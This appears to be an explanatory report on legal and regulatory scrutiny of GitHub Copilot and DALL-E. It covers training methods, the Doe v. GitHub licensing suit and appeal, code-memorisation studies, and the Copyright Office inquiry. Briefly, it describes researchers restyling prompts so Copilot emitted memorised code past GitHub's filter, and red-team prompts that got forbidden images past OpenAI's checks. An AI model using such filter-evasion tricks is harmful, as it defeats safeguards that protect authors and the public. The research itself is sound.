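# Public and regulatory scrutiny of AI coding and image tools such as GitHub Copilot and DALL-E

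## What the tools are and who can examine them

GitHub Copilot is an AI coding assistant that writes or completes computer code based on a prompt or the surrounding code. DALL-E was a series of AI image generators that made or edited pictures from written requests. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, built the DALL-E models and the first model used in Copilot. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, sells Copilot by subscription. Courts, copyright offices, regulators and security agencies in several countries have examined these tools and their successors.

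Scrutiny began over licensing, labour and consumer protection. The licensing question was whether, and on what conditions, a developer may train a model on other people's code and pictures. Programmers and artists also raised the concern that a tool trained on their work might compete with them for paid work. Consumer protection covers honest description and adequate safeguards. Authorities have since added market power, sexual images of real people (notably those users made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI), and the security of the code and data that pass through an assistant.

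### How the tools learn and answer

Both kinds of tool run on a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless at first. Training repeatedly shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the expected one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, as the U.S. Copyright Office describes in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

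A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, so the text itself supplies the correct answer. Software first splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number). The model estimates which token comes next, and training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. To answer a prompt, the trained model computes probabilities for the next token, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats the process. Code is text, so the same method produces programs.

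A version of OpenAI's Codex powered the early GitHub Copilot. To train Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories, or project folders, on GitHub. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had abnormally long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. The filters described in their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, concern the form of the files, and none sorts them by licence.

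Chen and colleagues then tested Codex on 164 programming problems. Each problem consisted of a function's opening line and a description of what the function should do. Codex completed the function, and automatic tests checked whether the code worked. It solved 28.8% of the problems on a single try and 70.2% when given a hundred tries at each, with one working answer counting as a success. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the training data came from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems.

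An autocomplete tool normally shows the user one suggestion and has no tests to help select it. When a variant of Codex with extra training on single functions generated a hundred answers per problem, choosing the most probable answer solved 44.5% of the problems, while using tests to choose solved 77.5%. Coding models have long since surpassed these scores, but the difference still matters to anyone reviewing the tools because the model ranks code by probability, and the most probable code may not work.

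Copilot includes software that runs before and after the language model. According to GitHub, Copilot's chat tool combines the user's prompt with other material, such as open files or repository data, and sends the result to a language model. A separate feature compares suggestions with publicly available code and, depending on the user's settings, either blocks matches or shows them with a reference to the source repository and any licence information.

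Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, credits part of the field's progress to large collections of such pairs from social media and the wider internet. The developer of Stable Diffusion, a rival to DALL-E, told the Copyright Office that it had trained its model on a filtered subset of two billion pairs. The common method is diffusion, in which software adds random noise to a picture during training and the model predicts the noise, using the caption as a guide. The trained model can then start from pure noise and a caption and remove noise step by step to produce a new picture.

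DALL-E 2 first turned the caption into a numerical summary of a picture's content and style, then used diffusion to turn that summary into an image (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*). OpenAI's later generators seem to work more like a language model, predicting a picture piece by piece, though heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* bases its account of the details on assumptions and observations.

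Image models also have filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request before it reaches the image model, on any text or picture the user supplies, and on the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For the more precise of its two models, 1.09% of those prompts produced a forbidden image that passed every check, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The prompts were deliberately hard, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use, which OpenAI put at 4 billion images a week in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

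### Why training and output raise separate questions

Questions about training data concern what the developer did before any customer used the tool. The U.S. Copyright Office identifies several points at which developers copy works. They download the works, move them between storage systems, convert their formats and make filtered subsets. They copy the collection again onto faster storage for training, and the training process briefly reproduces works as it feeds them to the model in batches. Under US law, an owner establishes a basic case of infringement by proving that the copyright is valid and that the developer copied original elements of the work. The owner can do this even if the finished tool never produces anything that resembles the work. The developer can then respond with a licence or a defence, chiefly fair use, which permits some copying without consent.

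Questions about output concern whether a particular block of code or picture reproduces someone's work and omits the author's name. Open-source licences, the terms under which programmers let others use published code, often require copies to carry the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers who sued over Copilot argued both an "input" and an "output" theory, and the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, treated the two separately in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026).

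The Copyright Office cites an image model that had memorised a portrait from its training data and returned a near-identical copy when given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz". The prompt contained only a name, so the portrait's creative expression must have come from the model's weights. The Office sees a strong argument that copying those weights therefore means copying the portrait, even for a company that had no part in the training. Some commenters told the Office that models contain only abstractions from their training examples, not copies. How much models memorise is still disputed and may vary between models.

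Outside copyright, a tool's output often matters more than how its training data was obtained. An image model trained only on properly licensed pictures could still make a nude image of a real person, and a coding assistant trained with every programmer's permission could still write insecure code. Conversely, a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code may prevent a bad output, but it does not address copying that took place during training.

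### Names and dates

OpenAI revealed DALL-E in 2021 and opened a public test version in mid-2022, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*. Codex and GitHub Copilot also date from 2021. By December 2022, GitHub was describing Copilot as powered by Codex and selling it to individuals for $10 a month and to businesses for $19 per user.

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, records that on 23 March 2023 the company withdrew the first Codex models from its API, the interface through which outside developers use its models. It had given three days' notice. OpenAI later reused the name Codex for newer coding models and for a tool that drafts code autonomously. Copilot kept its name and now draws on one or more language models. A complaint about "Copilot" or "Codex" from 2022 may therefore concern a model that OpenAI no longer offers.

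OpenAI replaced DALL-E more gradually. In March 2025 it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* reported that this would become the standard image tool for all users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described the new image generator as significantly more capable than DALL-E 3. It could produce photorealistic pictures and transform images that users supplied, which matters when the image is a photograph of a real person.

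Developers got the same technology under the name gpt-image-1 in April 2025, and an improved version, gpt-image-1.5, that December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026, and Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that the last DALL-E option inside ChatGPT would end on 30 August. The current generator, Images 2.6, dates from 4 November 2026. OpenAI has set 10 February 2027 as the shutdown date for gpt-image-2, the model behind Images 2.0.

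Microsoft has added to the confusion by giving the name Copilot to unrelated products, so a finding about one does not apply to the others. GitHub Copilot writes code. The Copilot in Microsoft 365 is an assistant that Microsoft added to its Office subscriptions, along with an image tool. Copilot Designer was a consumer image generator that ran on DALL-E 3, and Microsoft later called it Microsoft Designer or Image Creator. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reported that an engineer had complained about it to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

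### The bodies and their powers

Courts decide disputes between parties and can award damages, order a company to stop doing something, and settle what a statute means. Copyright offices have much less power over a company. The US office registers works, conducts studies and advises Congress. Its report on AI training expressly excludes opinions on specific cases. A judge may find such a report persuasive but need not follow it.

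Consumer and competition authorities can investigate companies and act against them, though their powers differ by country. The European Commission can itself fine a company for breaking competition law, while Australia's consumer regulator generally has to ask a court for a substantial penalty. Online-safety regulators such as Britain's Ofcom supervise services where people share material, and can demand information and impose fines. Data-protection authorities in the European Union can fine a company for mishandling personal data or order it to stop. Security agencies mostly publish advice, which a government may act on by banning its own staff from using a tool.

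No body on this list has protecting programmers' or artists' jobs as its main task. Labour concerns tend to come up under copyright law instead, where one factor in the fair use test is how the copying affects the market for the original work.

### The two halves of Section 5

In the United States, the FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which partly serves to protect consumers from "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (2025) considers a practice deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It considers a practice unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

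If a company advertises that its image generator blocks all sexual pictures but the generator does not, that would raise a question of deception. If the company made no promises, but its tool injured people who could not protect themselves, the question would be unfairness, and the FTC would have to weigh the injury against the tool's benefits.

The other half prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which include any conduct that would violate the main US antitrust laws, the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act. It concerns how a company treats competition in a market, for example whether it uses a dominant product to force customers to take its coding assistant too. The same sales practice could in principle raise questions under both halves, but each would require different evidence.

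A first breach of Section 5 ordinarily carries no fine by itself. Civil penalties mostly apply when a company later violates an FTC order or knowingly breaks a rule that the FTC has issued for practices it considers widespread. The FTC has to ask a federal court to impose them.

### From complaint to prohibition

News reports often run together events of very different legal weight. The table puts them in rough order, from weakest to strongest.

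| Form of scrutiny | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Public complaint | A person or group accuses a company, often in a letter to an authority | Nothing in law; the authority may take no action |
| Request for comment | An agency publishes questions and collects answers | No finding against any company |
| Civil investigative demand | An authority compels documents, testimony or written answers | That an inquiry exists |
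| Formal investigation | An authority opens a case on a suspected breach | A suspicion that the authority takes seriously |
| Lawsuit | A private party or an agency files claims in court | Allegations, until a court rules |
| Ruling | A court or tribunal decides a question | A result that binds the parties, subject to appeal |
| Prohibition | An order, rule or statute forbids the conduct | A duty, with penalties for breaking it |

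The order is by weight, not time. An FTC civil investigative demand, for instance, comes partway through an investigation. The recipient can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and if the recipient still refuses to answer, the Commission must go to court to enforce it. FTC investigations are generally non-public before a complaint, so outsiders often learn of one only because the company has disclosed it. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study with no enforcement purpose, and a headline may not make clear which kind of order a company received.

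A lawsuit ranks above a formal investigation only because it can lead directly to a binding decision. A plaintiff can file one without any official judgment that the claim has merit, whereas the FTC must have "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law before it issues its own complaint. A court that dismisses a case early usually assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy for them, so the dismissal does not settle whether the company did what the plaintiff alleged.

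The FTC can prohibit a practice without finding a company at fault. A company facing FTC charges may sign a consent agreement in which it admits no liability. If the Commission accepts the agreement, it takes public comment for thirty days and then decides whether to make the order final. Each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty.

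## GitHub Copilot and open-source licences

GitHub released Copilot to a limited group of testers on 29 June 2021, and within days programmers were arguing over whether it complied with the licences on the code it was trained on. The MIT licence, one of the less restrictive, allows almost any use as long as the author's copyright notice and the licence text stay with the code. Copyleft licences, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms.

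Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, told critics on the forum Hacker News that "training ML systems on public data is fair use" and that the output belongs to whoever operates the tool, as with a compiler. The comparison is weak because a compiler translates code that the programmer supplied into a form a machine can run, whereas a Copilot suggestion may contain code that somebody else wrote.

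### The campaigns of 2021 and 2022

In July 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording in which Copilot reproduced a famous function from the video game *Quake III Arena*, including the swearing in the original comments. The game's code is under the GPL, but when Ronacher prompted Copilot for a licence, it produced the wrong one. The recording showed that Copilot could copy existing code. It is a poor guide to ordinary use, though, because people had pasted that function into many projects, so it probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

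The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" later that month. It objected partly because Copilot was a closed service and using it meant running other software that the Foundation considers non-free. It was less certain about whether training infringes copyright and whether output could violate the GPL. It offered to pay for white papers on these questions and published a selection in February 2022.

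In *Give Up GitHub* (June 2022), the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces copyleft licences, announced that it would stop using GitHub for its own projects and urged other developers to leave too. The Conservancy had asked GitHub and Microsoft what case law supported Friedman's claims, which repositories and licences were in the training data, and why, if training needed no permission, Microsoft had left out the code of Windows and Office. It said it received no answers. The last question is awkward for Microsoft but proves little about the law, since a company may have commercial reasons to keep secret code out of a public tool's training data.

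In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, reported that Copilot had produced large pieces of Davis's sparse matrix code without attribution or a licence. Davis had switched on GitHub's filter, which is meant to block suggestions that match public code. A Copilot engineer replied that the output was similar to Davis's code but different. Much of the later litigation concerned the same disagreement over how close a suggestion must be to existing code before the law treats it as a copy.

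### The lawsuit and the claim it left out

Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer, began investigating Copilot with the Joseph Saveri Law Firm in autumn 2022. That November, they sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on behalf of two anonymous developers (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2024, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight*). Three more developers joined later. The case is a proposed class action, so the plaintiffs hope to represent everyone in the same position, but no court has yet approved a class.

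The programmers suing in *Doe v. GitHub* have never claimed direct or indirect copyright infringement, as the law firm BakerHostetler's *The Copilot Litigation* points out, although news reports often call it an infringement case. They relied mainly on the open-source licences, as contracts, and on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects copyright management information (the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work).

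Suing under section 1202 had practical advantages over suing for infringement. The owner of a US work generally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few open-source programmers do. An infringement claim would also have faced a fair use defence. Section 1202 also carries statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The original complaint calculated a minimum of $9 billion by assuming that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending suggestion, and counting the missing name, notice and licence terms as three violations. The figure illustrates the scale of the threat but does not estimate how much copying took place.

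### One function under three sets of rules

Suppose a programmer called Ana publishes a forty-line function that rounds a list of prices so that they still add up to the right total. Ana worked out an unusual way to handle awkward cases, and the file begins with Ana's copyright notice and the MIT licence. A stranger later types a similar function name, and Copilot suggests thirty-eight of Ana's lines with two variables renamed and without the notice. The stranger accepts the suggestion and sells a program that includes it.

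The MIT licence allows the program to be sold. The problem is the missing notice, which the licence requires in every copy and in "substantial portions" of the software. If Ana's whole project is this one function, its thirty-eight lines are surely a substantial portion. If the project runs to a million lines, the companies could argue that they are not. Ana would also have to show that the licence formed a contract with the company she is suing, and what the breach cost her when she was giving the code away. If she had chosen the GPL, the stranger might also have to release the source code of the program that now contains her function.

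In a copyright case, a court would first set aside whatever Ana cannot own, such as the mathematical method and any lines that the task more or less dictates, and then compare the rest of her code with the suggestion. Renaming two variables would not help the companies much, and neither would good faith, since infringement does not require intent. Ana would need to prove that the similarity came from copying, and the companies could argue fair use or rely on the licence. The licence is a weak defence if they ignored its conditions, because in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a US appeals court held that someone who breaks a condition of an open-source licence can be liable for infringement.

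Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, and distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed that information without authority. In either case the defendant must also know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement. If the stranger had downloaded Ana's file, deleted the three-line notice at the top and passed the file on, the removal would be obvious. Copilot instead predicted one token after another until it had produced thirty-eight familiar lines, and nobody deleted a notice from a file during that process.

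Ana could therefore have a decent claim under the licence and a plausible one for infringement, but none under section 1202(b). The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* argued for nearly four years that their section 1202(b) claim was valid too.

### The rulings claim by claim

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court for the Northern District of California first ruled on the case in May 2023. He summarised that ruling in his next one, *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), which dealt with an amended complaint containing eight claims. The table shows what happened to each claim. Dismissal "with leave" means that the programmers could rewrite the claim and try again.

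| Claim | May 2023 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Removing notices, or distributing code without them (section 1202(b)(1) and (3)) | Survived | Dismissal in January 2024 and, finally, in June 2024; Ninth Circuit affirmed in September 2026 |
| False or altered notices (section 1202(a) and (b)(2)) | Dismissal with leave | Absent from the amended complaint |
| Breach of open-source licences | Survived | Pending |
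| Breach of contract by selling licensed code | Not among the claims ruled on | Added in the amended complaint; pending |
| Interference with business relations, unjust enrichment, unfair competition, negligence | Dismissal with leave | Dismissal in January 2024, because federal copyright law displaces them |
| Fraud, false designation of origin, privacy claims | Dismissal with leave | Absent from the amended complaint |
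| Civil conspiracy, declaratory relief | Final dismissal | None |

The removal claim survived the first round because the programmers alleged that Copilot had at first reproduced notices along with code and that the companies had then changed it to stop doing so. In a passage of the order quoted on the Nexa mailing list, Tigar found it reasonable to infer that the companies had "intentionally designed the programs to remove CMI" (copyright management information). Because the case was at an early stage, the ruling did not determine what GitHub had actually done.

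The programmers could ask for an order against future copying but not for damages, because none of them had shown Copilot producing their own code. They fixed this by testing the tool. According to the amended complaint, Copilot completed a piece of Doe 1's MIT-licensed code with material that appeared on GitHub only in Doe 1's source file, and it reproduced Doe 2's GPL code with only "cosmetic" differences in wording. Given one of Doe 5's software tests and the name of the next, it completed the second test word for word.

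GitHub and OpenAI objected that the programmers had manufactured their own injury. They said nobody else would type such prompts, and there was no sign that anyone wanted to copy this code. "Maybe so," the judge wrote, but that did not affect whether the programmers could sue. US courts have long accepted plaintiffs who look for a violation in order to prove it, such as people who pose as tenants to test landlords for discrimination. Does 1, 2 and 5 could now seek damages, but not Does 3 and 4, who had no such examples.

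Tigar then dismissed most of the state-law claims as pre-empted, because federal copyright law displaces state claims for what amounts to the same right. The programmers said they were complaining about unauthorised use of their code, but Tigar thought they were trying to control who may reproduce and distribute it, which is what copyright covers. GitHub and OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss six of the eight claims, all except the two contract claims.

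### The identicality question

The sixth was the claim under section 1202(b). Tigar held that this section applies only where the copy without the notice is identical to the original work, a rule lawyers call the identicality requirement. The programmers had weakened their claim by writing in their complaint that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but that "even more often it is a modification".

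The programmers rewrote the claim to put more weight on exact copying, but Judge Tigar dismissed it again in June 2024, this time with no chance to revise it. According to The Verge's report on that order, they argued that GitHub let users receive identical code by turning the filter off, and they cited a study of how models memorise their training data. Tigar found that the examples were still not close enough to the originals. He also found that the study supported the defendants, because it said that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations".

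An appeal normally has to wait until the whole case is over, but on 27 September 2024 Tigar certified the ruling for an immediate appeal (Sinatra, 2024, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). The rest of the case was on hold during the appeal. A judge can certify a ruling this way only if there is substantial ground for difference of opinion about a controlling point of law. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, the question for the Ninth Circuit was whether section 1202(b)(1) and (3) impose an identicality requirement at all.

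### The arguments on appeal

The programmers began with the wording of section 1202(b), which does not contain the word "identical". The *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025) argued from the section's text, context and purpose that Congress had not meant to require identical copies. Under such a requirement, someone who copied a novel and deleted the author's name might escape liability by changing a single comma. The loophole would be very large for a model that reproduces text with small variations.

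The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an international association of scientific publishers filed a brief supporting the programmers. Newspapers and authors were bringing their own section 1202 claims against AI companies, and a strict requirement that copies be identical would make those claims harder to win where a model had paraphrased their work.

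Microsoft and OpenAI asked the court to uphold the dismissal and also argued that the programmers lacked standing because their injuries were hypothetical, according to Law360's case page, *Doe, et al. v. Github, Inc., et al* (2024). Several outside groups supported them, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that often opposes large technology companies. EFF (2025) argued that section 1202 covers the removal of a notice from an existing work and does not apply when a new work simply lacks one. It said any other reading would create a general right of attribution that Congress never enacted. EFF also said that courts across the country had adopted the identicality rule. Many have, but Tigar would have had little reason to certify the question if all of them had agreed.

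The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, joined another industry body, Chamber of Progress, in warning about side effects. CCIA (2025) said that people who share memes or alter pictures may also leave out a copyright notice, and that AI services answer hundreds of millions of queries a day. The concern about liability is understandable, since damages of $2,500 per query would add up quickly. But the knowledge requirements in section 1202(b) already provide a safeguard, because most people who crop a photograph for a joke don't know that they are helping anyone infringe. The meme example is therefore a weaker argument than EFF's point about the meaning of "remove".

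### The Ninth Circuit's opinion

The court heard the case on 11 February 2026 and decided it on 16 September, with Judge Eric Miller writing for a panel of three. On the first issue, the court held that the programmers had standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. They alleged in their complaint that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of code from its training data and that this possibility "is only increasing as the model scales". They also included the "essentially verbatim" examples from their own work. The court rejected the companies' argument that the injuries were hypothetical, but it made no finding that Copilot had copied anyone's code.

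The programmers lost on the claim itself. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a defendant can only "remove or alter" information that was already there. By the programmers' own account, Copilot produces a new block of code, which never carried Ana's notice or anyone else's. The court wrote that someone who makes a new work and leaves the information out "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, whose title misidentifies the appeals court as a district court). Miller also declined to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims". The claim about distributing stripped copies also fails because it depends on an earlier removal.

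The court does not seem to have adopted the identicality rule as a separate requirement. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a plaintiff must allege that the defendant removed or altered copyright information "from copies of existing protected works", and the absence of a notice from a similar or derivative work is not enough. The court also recognised that similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal. If someone copies a book without the author's name and changes one comma, the change should not defeat the claim, because the near-perfect match suggests that the copier began with the original and deleted the name.

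For coding assistants, the new test may be harder to meet than the old one. A programmer who caught Copilot producing an exact copy had a possible claim under the identicality rule. The Ninth Circuit treats even an exact match as only evidence, so the programmer must still explain how someone removed the notice from an existing copy. A fair objection is that copyright lawyers would not ordinarily call a word-for-word reproduction a "new work", however the machine produced it. The court's answer appears to be that such a reproduction may well infringe copyright, but these programmers did not bring an infringement claim.

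### The theory about training

A claim that licence notices were removed during training might have fitted the court's test better. Many of the files that AI developers copy for training begin with such a notice. If a developer's software strips the notices out while preparing the files, it removes information from copies of existing works. At the hearing, the programmers' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, argued that the companies strip notices both during training and in the output, according to a report excerpted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026).

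The Ninth Circuit refused to consider the training theory, holding that the programmers had forfeited it by not properly raising it in the lower court. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* attributes the forfeiture to a failure to give the court sufficient notice. Miller said the "complaint is not about training."

Another plaintiff could still bring that claim, but would need evidence that the developer stripped notices and would have to connect the stripping to an infringement. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same district as Tigar, rejected a similar claim by authors against Meta. Chhabria had already found Meta's training to be fair use on the evidence in that case, so there was no infringement that removing the notices could have concealed. But in New York, Judge Jed Rakoff allowed the news site The Intercept to pursue a claim that OpenAI had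 removed authors' names and other information from the site's articles before training.

### Reactions and what remains

Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. CCIA, which represents technology companies, also welcomed it, but conceded that AI-generated code can still lead to liability under copyright law or the DMCA. The headline of CCIA's article, "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training", overstates what the court decided. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Vaughan-Nichols that the decision was "very easy to overread" and noted that it leaves open whether generated code infringes.

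The opinion binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where many of the AI cases are. Anthropic cited it the next day in a case where music publishers accuse the company of copying song lyrics and removing the information attached to them. Anthropic argued that the GitHub ruling supported its request to dismiss the removal claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). When PayAuthors reported this, the judge had not yet heard the motions, and the hearing was set for 21 October. The publishers also claim ordinary infringement of 499 lyrics, a claim the GitHub ruling does not address.

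Any request for a rehearing was due within fourteen days of the decision unless the court allowed more time. No request appears in news coverage, although such a filing could easily go unreported. Without a rehearing, the programmers have until 15 December 2026 to ask the US Supreme Court to take the case.

Two contract claims remain before Judge Tigar. The first is that the companies broke the open-source licences by using and reproducing code without attribution. Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of an open-source licence, told Vaughan-Nichols that the appeal had not decided whether the companies honoured those licences. The second claim concerns the sale of licensed code. GitHub's terms of service let the company store, display and analyse what users upload, but state that this does not include a right to sell it. GitHub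 can reply that it sells access to a tool, not users' repositories.

Even if the programmers win on these claims, the companies might not have to pay much. Tigar's June 2024 order also struck out the requests for punitive damages and for the profits the companies had made from the code, according to The Verge. The programmers can still seek compensation for their losses, though these are hard to prove when they gave the code away, and possibly an order to change how Copilot works.

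### How often assistants copy

The appeals court could accept the programmers' examples as given, but a trial court would have to test them. The size of any award or the terms of any court order would depend on how often Copilot reproduces other people's code. Published estimates range from a few suggestions in a hundred thousand to almost half of all attempts, mostly because researchers measured different things.

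The lowest estimate of how often Copilot reproduces its training data comes from GitHub. In *Research recitation* (2021), Albert Ziegler, a researcher at the company, examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to about 300 employees up to May 2021. Software found 473 suggestions that shared a run of at least sixty words or symbols with the training data. Ziegler checked these by hand and discarded repeats, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and code that almost anyone would write the same way. Forty-one cases remained, which is 0.009% of the suggestions, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool.

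All forty-one passages appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and most in more than a hundred. Copilot mainly reproduced passages that many people had already copied, often at the start of a file, where it had little context. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the study covered one programming language and only GitHub's own staff, and its sixty-word threshold would miss a short but distinctive function. Ziegler's sample also contained few prompts like those of the programmers in the lawsuit, who gave Copilot the opening lines of their own code.

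GitHub has since given a higher figure, saying that typically less than 1% of suggestions match public code. The figure covers all matches of about 150 characters or more, including the boilerplate that Ziegler excluded.

*LiCoEval*, an independent study by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), tested fourteen other models by prompting them with the openings of real open-source functions. It looked for output so similar to the original code that the model was unlikely to have written it independently. Even the best performers produced such code 0.88% to 2.01% of the time. Most of the models also failed to give accurate licence information for the code they reproduced, especially copyleft code.

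In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) selected training examples that looked likely to be extractable and recovered 47% of them from CodeGen, an openly available model. The figure shows how much a determined person can recover, but has little bearing on what a programmer sees in ordinary use.

These rates were measured on models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones could copy more or less. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models memorise more, that models are most likely to memorise repeated passages, and that longer prompts draw out more memorised text. This gives some support to the programmers' claim that copying increases with scale. Developers can reduce copying by deleting duplicates from the training data or, as GitHub does,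 by filtering the output.

Even at Ziegler's low rate of one case per user every ten weeks, a million regular users would receive about 100,000 copied passages a week. Many of those would be repeats of the same few passages, and many would be too commonplace for anyone to own. The number that would breach a licence is unknown.

### GitHub's filter and code references

GitHub added its filter for matching code when it put Copilot on general sale in June 2022. Before Copilot shows a suggestion, the filter compares it and some of the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub.

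GitHub later added code references as an alternative to blocking matches. It previewed the idea on 1 November 2022, two days before the programmers sued, and released a test version in August 2023. In Ana's case, the stranger would see her project and the MIT licence, and could paste in the notice. This is arguably the better remedy for the attribution condition, because it lets the user take the code on the terms its author set, while blocking only avoids one breach. But the user has to read the reference, and if a passage appears in 300 repositories under six different licences, the user may still not be able to tell who wrote it.

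Both features search an index of public GitHub repositories that the company refreshes every few months, so they miss very recent code and anything hosted elsewhere. They also miss copies that differ enough in form. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) made small changes to the style of prompts, such as writing them in capital letters, and got Copilot to reproduce memorised code in a different style that passed the filter. That may explain how Tim Davis saw code he recognised with matches blocked.

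Since 2023 Microsoft has promised in its contracts to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output and to cover any damages, provided that they use the safeguards it specifies. For GitHub Copilot this has meant setting the filter to block. Individual subscribers do not get the same promise.

### No licensing case by a regulator

No regulator appears to have opened a case on whether a coding assistant complies with open-source licences, largely because a licence is a private permission that only the copyright owner is entitled to enforce. A consumer authority could step in if a company made false claims about its filter, but that would be a case about advertising. The US Copyright Office has studied AI training without ruling on any product, and the European Union's copyright duties apply to the makers of general-purpose models as a class. For now, enforcement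 of these licences against GitHub depends on the two remaining contract claims brought by five anonymous programmers.

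## The US Copyright Office's inquiry into generative AI

In 2023 the US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, began an inquiry into whether training AI on copyrighted work infringes copyright and whether anyone owns what an AI tool produces. The programmers who sued over Copilot never asked a court to decide whether training on their code was infringement. Because the Office only advises and registers works, it cannot fine OpenAI or order the company to retrain a model. It can refuse to register a picture made with DALL-E, but that affects the person who made the picture rather than OpenAI.

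### The notice and the comments

The Office began in March 2023 with guidance on registering works that contain AI-generated material. It held listening sessions that spring, including one on literary works and software and another on visual arts. On 30 August it published a notice of inquiry with questions about how developers collect works, whether fair use covers training and what licences are available. It had received more than 10,000 comments by December, according to its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

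Microsoft and GitHub filed a joint comment arguing that training is highly transformative, which in fair use law means that it uses works for a substantially new purpose. They also argued that developers could not realistically get consent for all the material they need, and that a licensing requirement would limit AI development to the few companies able to pay. That may be true, although Microsoft is one of those companies. OpenAI also defended training as fair use. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, called it "doubtful" that generative AI could exist without the fair use defence.

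The Graphic Artists Guild objected that image generators mimic the pictures in their training data and produce images that compete with or replace the originals. It pointed to LAION, a collection of more than five billion images gathered from the web, which it said included material from piracy sites. One artist, Bonnie Smith, told the U.S. Copyright Office that unregulated AI tools were "actively threatening my ability to get jobs in my field". In its own comment, the FTC suggested that training on pirated work could sometimes breach Section 5 of the FTC Act.

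The Office answered in three reports. It published the first, on digital replicas, in July 2024 and the second, on copyright in AI output, in January 2025. It released the third, on AI training, in May 2025 as a "pre-publication version".

### Digital replicas and artistic style

A digital replica is a realistic imitation of a real person's voice or appearance. Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* (2025) noted that the Office's first report found an "urgent need" for a federal law against unauthorised replicas. The Office wanted the law, which only Congress can pass, to protect everyone, including people who have never made money from their faces or voices.

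Some artists had asked for similar protection against tools that imitate their style. The Office sympathised but did not recommend it, because copyright has never protected style. The proposed law would therefore not cover an image generator that produces a new picture in a living illustrator's style. The illustrator would instead need to show that the picture copied a particular work, or that the developer infringed copyright during training.

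### Human authorship in four pictures

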